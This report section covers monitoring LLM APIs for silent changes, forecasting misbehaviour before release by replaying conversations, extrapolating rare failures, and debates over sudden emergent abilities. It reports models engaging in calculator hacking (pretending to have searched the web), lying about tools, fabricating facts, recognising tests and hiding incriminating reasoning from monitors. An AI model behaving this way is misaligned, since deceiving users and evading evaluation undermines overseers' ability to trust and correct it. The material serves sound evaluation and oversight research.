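Log probability tracking detected much smaller changes than the other two methods. It reliably detected the deletion of 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas the benchmark questions required a deletion of about 6% and Model Equality Testing required 50%. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

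*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) looks weak here partly because it was designed to detect larger changes. The test checks whether a provider serves the model it advertises. It collects completions from the provider and from a trusted copy, then counts the positions at which two completions have the same character. If completions from the same source match more often than completions from different sources, the sources probably differ. With ten completions per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that were watermarked or quantized (stored at lower precision to save money).

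In summer 2024 they applied the test to 31 endpoints that served Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, points out that a pass is weaker evidence than a failure because the test covers only the prompts used.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

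For the field study, Chauvin and colleagues compared each 24-hour window with the one before it. They had no record of real changes to check against, so they set a strict rule, counting a change only when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means that the listed tokens' probabilities had typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, a much larger shift than the one in the three-token example.

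Even so, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, at seven of the ten providers. Two of the 37 were on free endpoints whose paid versions also changed, so there were slightly fewer separate events. The 37 changes amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year. A company that relied on five such endpoints should expect about four a year, and more if smaller shifts matter to it. Comparing adjacent days would also have missed gradual drift, because the baseline moves with it.

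All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable because the weights published for download don't change. These models also made up most of the sample, so it is fairer to compare changes per unit of monitoring time. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had 3 changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The other seven providers had 34 changes in 31.5 endpoint-years, about four times the rate.

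The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed a change, so the study's false alarm rate is unknown.

### What an alarm leaves open

The method detects changes but can't show whether they matter. On one endpoint run by the provider Chutes, the listed tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the software that converts text into tokens. Other alarms could come from new chips, a quantized model or new safety training. It makes sense to run a slower test of behaviour, such as Kaplan's, only after an alarm.

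A one-token test would miss changes that don't affect the first token. For example, a provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop. A dishonest provider could also evade the test by recognising the letter "x" and returning a saved answer.

The largest obstacle is access to log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues tried every endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and only 164 of the 710 that responded (23%) returned them. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. This is a minor obstacle, since at the same prices it would raise the yearly cost from 14 cents to about $1.70.

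### Successors that need only text

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same lead author, describes a method that doesn't need log probabilities. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two or more first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature 0, most prompts give the same first token every time, but with a border input the first token varies because rounding noise breaks the tie. Even a tiny change to the weights can make the model return the same one consistently.

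To find border inputs, the researchers send short random prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. They sample each of these 50 times as a baseline, then check five of them with three requests each. Using several prompts matters because, if two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model has a one in four chance of giving the same token three times in a row on one prompt, but only about a one in 1,000 chance of doing so on all five.

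On an extended version of TinyChange, this method reached an AUC of 0.9, and running a full test every hour cost $2.20 a year. The best rival that used only text reached 0.88 and cost $67. The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 live endpoints, although they had excluded expensive models. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog explains one. On 29 January, the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model.

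*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests every few hours, using the same prompts for every endpoint, and accumulates evidence over time. In trials it detected a new model version, different serving software and quantization at the next check, but it took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 it raised an alarm about the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The monitor was less useful on DeepInfra's endpoint for the model Kimi K2, where it had reported a change at nearly every check in November.

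Relays are companies that resell access to other firms' models, and they could save money by substituting a cheaper one. Other recent tests check for this by comparing a relay with the official service at one point in time. A customer could use the same method to compare a service with its own past behaviour.

- Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ask for obscure facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where it often repeats a characteristic wrong answer. Seven of 28 relay endpoints did not match the official model. Auditing GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67.
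- Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Five such questions, asked 50 times each, distinguished nearly all pairs of 16 models. For the four models they priced, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048.
- Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, record which of several equivalent tools a model prefers, for example when it schedules a meeting. This works even if the service hides the model's text.

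A test for substitution and a test for drift should treat a hidden system prompt differently. Wang and colleagues added three system messages, one of them just a space, to five models whose weights stayed the same. Model Equality Testing flagged a different model in 10 of the 15 cases, and the tool test did so in 1. For an auditor about to accuse a relay of fraud, those 10 results are false alarms. But a customer looking for drift would want to know about a new system prompt, and the tool test would usually miss it. When Wang and colleagues scanned 75 OpenRouter endpoints, the token counts on 44% of them did not match the model's official format, and some of those endpoints were adding hidden prompts.

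### Three altered prompts on X

Chauvin and colleagues cite three 2025 incidents with xAI's chatbot Grok as a reason to monitor AI services. Their method would probably have missed all three, because it queries models through an API, while the altered instructions were in Grok's public products.

In February an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok's system prompt telling Grok to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users could read the prompt, and several spotted the new line. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation, according to Fortune (2025).

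The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. For a few hours Grok's account on X brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts, including a question about a baseball player's statistics, as 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, said someone had bypassed its code review, and promised further checks (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025)). The company then published Grok's system prompts on GitHub.

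The third incident happened even though xAI had published instructions for Grok on GitHub. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update late on 7 July restored old instructions that affected how the bot interpreted users' posts, and it stayed live for 16 hours. Grok praised Hitler and repeated antisemitic claims. xAI blamed the prompt, not the underlying model. Willison (2025) noted that xAI had not published the instructions it blamed, so anyone relying on the GitHub copy would have seen nothing wrong.

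A check on the public version of Grok has to reach it the way users do, by posting fixed questions to its account on X and reading the replies. An ordinary question about baseball could have revealed the May fault. The July fault made Grok echo the posts it was answering, even extremist ones, so a test would have needed hostile posts in the thread as well as a neutral question. Claude Code also has to be checked through the product itself, since its faults in 2026 did not affect the API.

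Such a check also has to run often, because comparing two full days would have been too slow for a fault that lasted 16 hours. The check can be small when the fault is this blatant. If one reply in five had been plainly off-topic or abusive, ten questions an hour would have had an 89% chance of producing at least one such reply in the first hour.

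## Forecasting a new model's misbehaviour from old conversations

An hourly check on a public product can find a fault only after it has reached users. A developer can look before release, because it already has the new model and a large store of conversations with the old one. OpenAI's method, called deployment simulation, replays old conversations with the new model and counts how often the replies go wrong. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues reported in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* how well such forecasts had matched what happened after release for OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

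### Five steps

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Give an AI judge fixed instructions for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
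5. After release, run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and report how close the forecast was.

The simulation keeps the old mix of inputs, P(X), but replaces the old model's behaviour, Q(r|x), with the new model's. It also covers satisfied users, unlike a search for conversations in which the user's mood worsens.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished work. The sample left out business accounts, the API, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file. A company that uses the models through the API therefore can't assume the forecasts apply to its traffic.

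The simulation also stops after one reply, so it can't show how a user would have reacted to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. It might still help with faults that build up over a long conversation, since the earlier turns in each sample come from the old model.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The simplest way to judge a forecast is by whether it gets the direction of a change right. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation got the direction right for 12. OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got 7 right. Three of its six misses were for extremism, where no model failed on any of the prompts, so the test could not show a change. In ordinary traffic, the rate of extremist content changed each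 time, once by a factor of 18.

Thirteen cases is a small sample, and nine of them come from releases that OpenAI analysed in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026. After the release, it improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

The forecasts of actual rates were also fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

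| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Forecasting that nothing will change takes much less work, and the simulation did not beat that forecast over all 20 categories (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer in 11 categories, but the scoring method gives most weight to large misses in common categories. The simulation's large misses on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed its excellent forecast for lying about tools.

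Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had the lower error in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison is biased in the simulation's favour, because the "no change" forecast is by definition off by at least that factor in those categories. Nobody knows before release which categories they will be.

A developer can tell which forecasts differ from the old rate. Eight of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 differed from it by a factor of at least 1.5, and five of those eight were right about the direction of change. The other three, for harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, were for large falls, but the rates rose. Such errors are more dangerous than wrongly forecasting a rise because they could lead a developer to relax. On this evidence, a forecast rise is a good reason to investigate before release, but a forecast fall deserves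 little weight until real traffic confirms it.

### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. This began with GPT-5.1. The forum user Jayjader quotes OpenAI's explanation that a training bug had rewarded superficial use of web tools. Calculator hacking went on to make up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour.

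When the team later replayed GPT-5's conversations using GPT-5.1, the automated audit found calculator hacking, which GPT-5 had never shown. OpenAI could therefore have caught it before release. OpenAI lacked this kind of search when GPT-4o became sycophantic in April 2025. But calculator hacking was the only new fault the team knew of in this period, and it was fairly common, so we can infer little from it about how many rarer faults the audit would miss.

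The simulation did much worse at estimating the rate a few months later. It put calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 at 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the team also ran GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own conversations, after release. That splits the error in two:

forecast / observed = (rate on old conversations / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / observed)

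The first ratio shows the effect of using older conversations. The second shows the effect of the artificial environment, since only the surrounding software differs from real use.

Nearly all the error in the worst forecasts came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. The team suspects the main cause was that it used different software from that serving real users, a mismatch it has since corrected. This explanation is plausible because calculator hacking involves misusing a tool.

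Running a model on its own conversations works like Kaplan's null test, because the right answer is known in advance. Before a release, a developer can run this check on the model being replaced. If the simulation can't reproduce that model's rate of some misbehaviour, its forecast of the new model's rate deserves little trust.

Older conversations caused smaller errors, but the team found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. The largest changes still came with new models. OpenAI had altered system prompts during this period, so the weekly variation was not all due to users. Whatever the cause, conversations from the last month are probably a better basis for a forecast than a sample spread over half a year.

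### Whether the model can tell

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which would make the forecast too low. According to OpenAI, this evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Replayed conversations should be harder to recognise as tests because real people wrote them. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways.

| Measure | Real traffic | Simulation | Tests for scheming | Tests for cheating |
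|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model labels the transcript a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 100% | 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| The model reasons about graders or oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The separate copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its mistakes on real traffic often involved people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

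The 26.8% figure pools 15 tests of very different sizes. One test, about sabotaging safety research, supplied well over half the samples and had a rate of 44%, while eight of the others had a rate of zero. The contrast with real traffic is large on all three measures, but less uniform than the pooled numbers suggest.

The last two measures also depend on the model writing down its suspicions, which is becoming less reliable. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model had more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information. Transformer reported that the safety lab Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehaviour in its tests substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra recognised tests more often. Replayed conversations avoid the clues that reveal an artificial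 test, but many of the judges that count misbehaviour in them still read the model's reasoning to work out its intent.

### Simulated tools for agents

An agent's conversations are harder to replay than a chatbot's. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. An unreleased model with access to live systems could also do the damage that the developer wants to predict.

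OpenAI's solution is to have another model simulate the tools' responses. The team tested this on about 120,000 tasks that employees had given to Codex. At first, a judge shown a real and a simulated run side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulating model the original run, a copy of the code as it had been at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With these additions, the judge chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

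GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour in the simulation were close to its rates in real use, just about within the margin of error. This is better evidence than the simulation's ability to fool a judge, because a simulation can do that and still give the wrong rates. Simulated tools therefore look promising for agents, though the team tested them only on OpenAI's own staff and only on tasks for which it had a complete copy of the code.

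OpenAI has since used simulation for the release of GPT-6 Astra. On more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is probably a real improvement, since Astra also did better in other alignment tests. But if the flags depended partly on what the models wrote in their reasoning, Astra could have received fewer partly because its reasoning revealed less.

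### A version for outsiders

Only the developer has its users' private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried using WildChat instead, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to publication in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI regenerated the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations with each of several newer models and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real traffic.

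The forecasts were better than the age of the data would suggest. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat prompts, at about the rate seen in real use. But the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a given category only 64% of the time, so they are a weak guide to whether an update has made behaviour worse.

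Outsiders can't usually see a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for the misalignment categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect varied by category. Estimates of how often a model conceals its uncertainty became about three times worse, which makes sense because the judge has to know what the model was unsure about.

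WildChat is least useful for forecasting how agents will misbehave. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll found much larger forecasting errors for the six categories most closely tied to tools and longer tasks.

Sheahan and Carroll also ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also appeared in a comparison made with Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings of those models were nearly identical. The researchers suggest this may be because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect common failures, such as invented facts, that both methods pick up. That seems at least as likely as the possibility that ordinary conversations reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are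 high.

### What zero cases can rule out

A simulation can only count failures that occur in its sample. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding no failures in 100,000 replies is (1 − p)^100,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 100,000. So the true rate could still be 3 in 100,000 even if the simulation finds none, and a service that answers a billion messages a day would then produce 30,000 failures daily.

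Finding a fault that nobody has listed takes more data, because one odd reply may not attract attention. For GPT-5.4, the team assumed that its audit would notice any new fault that appeared at least ten times. Under that assumption, even 700,000 conversations let the team rule out only new faults with a rate above about 3 in 100,000. The assumption is largely untested.

OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case of a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations.

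A developer can improve the estimate by sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. If a simple filter can pick out 1% of conversations that contain 90% of those one-in-10-million failures, a million replies drawn from that 1% would contain about nine failures on average, instead of 0.1. The filter would miss the other 10% of failures, and the developer would still have no way to count them.

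### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk of failures that have not happened yet. Each prompt has a probability of producing a failure, which can be measured even when it is tiny. Two prompts may both have produced only safe replies, yet one may be a thousand times more likely to fail next time. The method uses the highest failure probabilities in one set of prompts to estimate the highest in a much larger set.

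It first converts each prompt's failure probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. For the highest scores, the logarithm of this share often lies close to a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores. To estimate the score that one prompt in n will exceed, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ:

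Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

In a made-up test of 1,000 prompts, 1% have a failure probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and 0.1% have one of at least 1 in 1,000. The line through these two points has a = −8.0 and b = −22.4. For n = 100,000, the formula gives a score of −1.36, or a probability of about 2%. So if the new system receives 100,000 such prompts, the worst prompt should cause a failure about one time in 50, although no prompt in the test had a failure probability much above 1 in 1,000.

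A system that is safe at small scale can therefore become unsafe at large scale without any drift, because users send more prompts, some of them worse than any in the test.

### How accurate the extrapolation was

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude write 100,000 requests for dangerous information about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. They then measured how likely four Claude models were to reply with one particular harmful sentence. Measuring this probability takes only one pass through the model, so it is much faster than sampling thousands of replies. But it understates the danger, because a model could word the same information in many other ways.

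Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 requests, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. But across all the sizes tested, the average error was about a factor of 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been very far out. A simpler method, fitting a normal curve to all the scores, had an average error of about a factor of 250 (2.4 orders of magnitude). It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

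The extrapolation was more accurate in a smaller test that counted harmful replies instead of using the shortcut, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Errors were also fairly small when the researchers tried 100,000 different system prompts on questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. However, those questions were multiple-choice, and a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do as an agent.

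These forecasts are useful for deciding where to look, but they are too rough to certify a product as safe. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, while going from a test of 10,000 prompts to a year of use of a popular service could mean a factor of many millions. They also drew the test prompts and the later ones from the same source, but in a real deployment these come from different sources.

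### Why the forecast can be too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the errors come from. Some of the error is chance, because the method estimates how rare each high-scoring prompt is from its rank in a small sample. With ten scores, this tends to make the forecast too high, which an earlier version of the paper, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, noted is the safer direction to err.

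The true scores may also curve away from the straight line, making the forecast too high or too low. The most worrying source of error is a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. Suppose one prompt in 500 uses an especially effective trick. A test of 250 prompts has a 61% chance of containing none, in which case the line describes only the ordinary prompts. A later set of 2,050 prompts has a 98% chance of containing at least one.

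Real prompts seem to have this problem. Schwarzer and Niekum took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases it was too low by a factor of about 60, although the later set was only eight times as large as the test set. Jones and colleagues' forecasts had mostly been too high, probably in part because all their requests for each substance came from one set of instructions and so were more alike than real traffic.

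Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures fall on the line, instead of changing the forecast. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2. This training can make a model more predictable by making it worse. When they trained without a safeguard, the forecast improved, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from 11% to over 50%. Training on the score may also teach a model to fail in ways that the score doesn't measure, so a team that tries this needs a separate test that it never uses in training.

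### Cheaper estimates of small probabilities

The extrapolation needs a failure probability for each prompt, and estimating a small probability by direct sampling takes many samples. A single reply can miss such failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. The model complied with 1.6% of them when it gave its most probable answer, but complied at least once with 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers per request.

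Researchers used importance sampling to estimate the probability of harmful answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall than direct sampling. They altered the model's activations to make an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers, then sampled from that version. To correct for the alteration, they weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the unsafe one. For example, if half the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them, the original's failure probability is 0.5 / 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of that size.

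The same experiments show why a fixed list of prompts is a poor basis for an estimate. For a question about spreading xenophobia, the model Phi-4 had a failure probability of about one in a million. An innocent rewording raised it to 19%. A developer who tested only the first wording would have concluded that the model was safe on this subject. Once each estimate takes little compute, including several paraphrases of each question adds little to the total.

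Importance sampling requires the model's weights, so customers can't use it on a closed service. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and replies. It narrows the search in stages. For example, it might keep the worst tenth of a first sample, generate similar prompts, keep the worst tenth of those, and repeat. After three stages, the remaining prompts represent one in 1,000 of the original distribution (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). With as few as 200 replies, the researchers could estimate how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write extremely long answers.

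The prompts are generated by a mathematical procedure and do not resemble what people ask. Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how often a model misbehaves in real use. The results could still help compare an old version with a new one, because both can be tested on the same distribution of prompts. But the researchers tested only for overlong and repetitive answers, and it isn't clear that such prompts would bring out deception or dangerous advice.

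### When the users change

All these forecasts assume that future requests will resemble past ones, and a more capable model makes that less likely. People give it harder tasks and connect it to new tools. Attackers study its refusals and write new prompts after the developer has taken its sample. Running a larger simulation or fitting a better line cannot show how the model will respond to a kind of request that is missing from the data.

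Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecast after release. A developer could keep measuring failure probabilities on a sample of live prompts and refit the line as the highest scores come in. If those scores rise faster than forecast, the developer can add safeguards or restrict a feature before the first serious failure. A developer using deployment simulation could similarly rerun the judges on real traffic within days of a release, starting with the categories where the forecast was lower than the old rate.

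## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models are trained

Deployment simulation requires a finished model, but a developer may want to know which new abilities a model will have while still planning or training it. Smaller models and earlier checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) give some warning if abilities grow gradually, but if abilities appear suddenly, scores on tests of those abilities may stay near zero until it is too late to prepare.

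Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether abilities appear suddenly, partly because they use "sudden" in three senses. An ability may be absent from small models but present in somewhat larger ones. It may appear within a short stretch of one model's training. Or it may be absent from one public release and present in the next. Outsiders usually see only the third kind, which can happen even if the ability grew gradually during development.

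### The claim of 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores on such an ability stay near the level of guessing until models reach a certain size, then rise well above that level. They argued that nobody could predict the rise by extrapolating from the smaller models.

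One of their graphs shows a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did so until 68 billion. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give figures for three-digit addition alone: 1% correct at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. (They also object to the word "emergent", which in other sciences refers to a new organisation that allows a simpler description of a system, whether or not it arises suddenly.)

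The size at which an ability appears can vary between models. On 14 tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did little better than guessing, a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better, although it was less than half their size. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason. A safety rule that requires tests only above a certain size could miss a smaller model with the same ability.

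A model's failure at a task is also weak evidence that a larger model will fail. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without a major change in design.

### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

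*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how answers were scored. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a correct answer is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens per answer | Fully correct answers |
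|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising the accuracy per token from 0.5 to 0.7 adds only 3 points to the final score, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.99 adds 80. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model with an accuracy of 0.5 per token has a 91% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, so the tester would probably report that it lacks the ability.

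The GPT-3 figures look less dramatic after the same calculation. Assuming three-digit answers, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. Per-digit accuracy therefore rises by about 19 points per doubling of model size up to 13 billion parameters, and by about 13 points per doubling after that. GPT-3 had no size between 13 and 175 billion, so the graph shows nearly four doublings as a single step. This is only a rough check, because some answers have four digits and errors in neighbouring digits are related.

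Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance on the longer answers jumped when they scored by exact match. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, and the improvement became smooth. With a larger test, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

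"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" analysed published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the claimed cases used either exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, but that share is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench tasks use those two measures. The results for the LaMDA model are better evidence. Its jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

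Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this objection. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, small models assigned steadily higher probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. But they could not use this to predict the model size at which the scores would start to rise.

Even where the objection holds, the jump in the final score can matter. A program with one wrong character may not run, and a simulated cyberattack succeeds only if every stage does. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is useful in practice because a smoother measure may give earlier warning. In the ten-token example, a team that has seen accuracy per token rise from 0.7 to 0.8 can calculate that a further rise to 0.9 would roughly triple the share of correct answers.

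### Jumps under continuous measures

Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that real jumps are impossible, and later work found some that remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice exams during training: MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval. It compared performance with the model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Once the loss fell below a certain level, accuracy and the probability given to the correct answer began to rise, and the Brier score began to improve.

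This seems to conflict with the LaMDA result, but the tasks, models and horizontal axes all differed. Some jumps can be caused by how the task is scored while others are real, so a tester would have to check each ability separately.

A real jump in a test score may not reflect a jump in the ability the test is meant to measure. Doing well on MMLU requires both knowledge and answering in the right format, and a model can learn the format suddenly. If a model goes from 0% to 25% on a four-option multiple-choice quiz about dangerous chemistry, it may only have learned to reply with a letter.

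### Identical models, different outcomes

Most graphs of score against model size show one training run per size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, instead trained many copies of each model with the same design and data but different random seeds. The seed determined each copy's initial weights and the order of its training examples.

In one experiment, small models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. Each model size was trained with 200 random seeds, and the runs often split into two groups, one that succeeded and one that mostly failed. As model size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success.

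This can mislead a laboratory that trains only one model per size. Suppose the chance of learning a task is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive sizes. The laboratory then has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success. A second laboratory repeating the experiment may see the jump at a different size, and each may conclude that it has found the threshold.

Zhao and colleagues found a real minimum model size for the addition task. Highly successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, but most runs succeeded only at larger sizes. A lucky run can therefore succeed at a size well below the one where success is typical, and a developer who does only one run per size will probably miss that first success.

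The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. As models grew wider, average accuracy on a counting task fell over part of the range because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

They then tried language models. Training these from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they took the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, randomised its last attention layer and output layer, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most of the 80 copies scored near zero. At 10%, one group stayed near zero and another reached at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. The split at 10% was also clear in the loss (p < 0.001).

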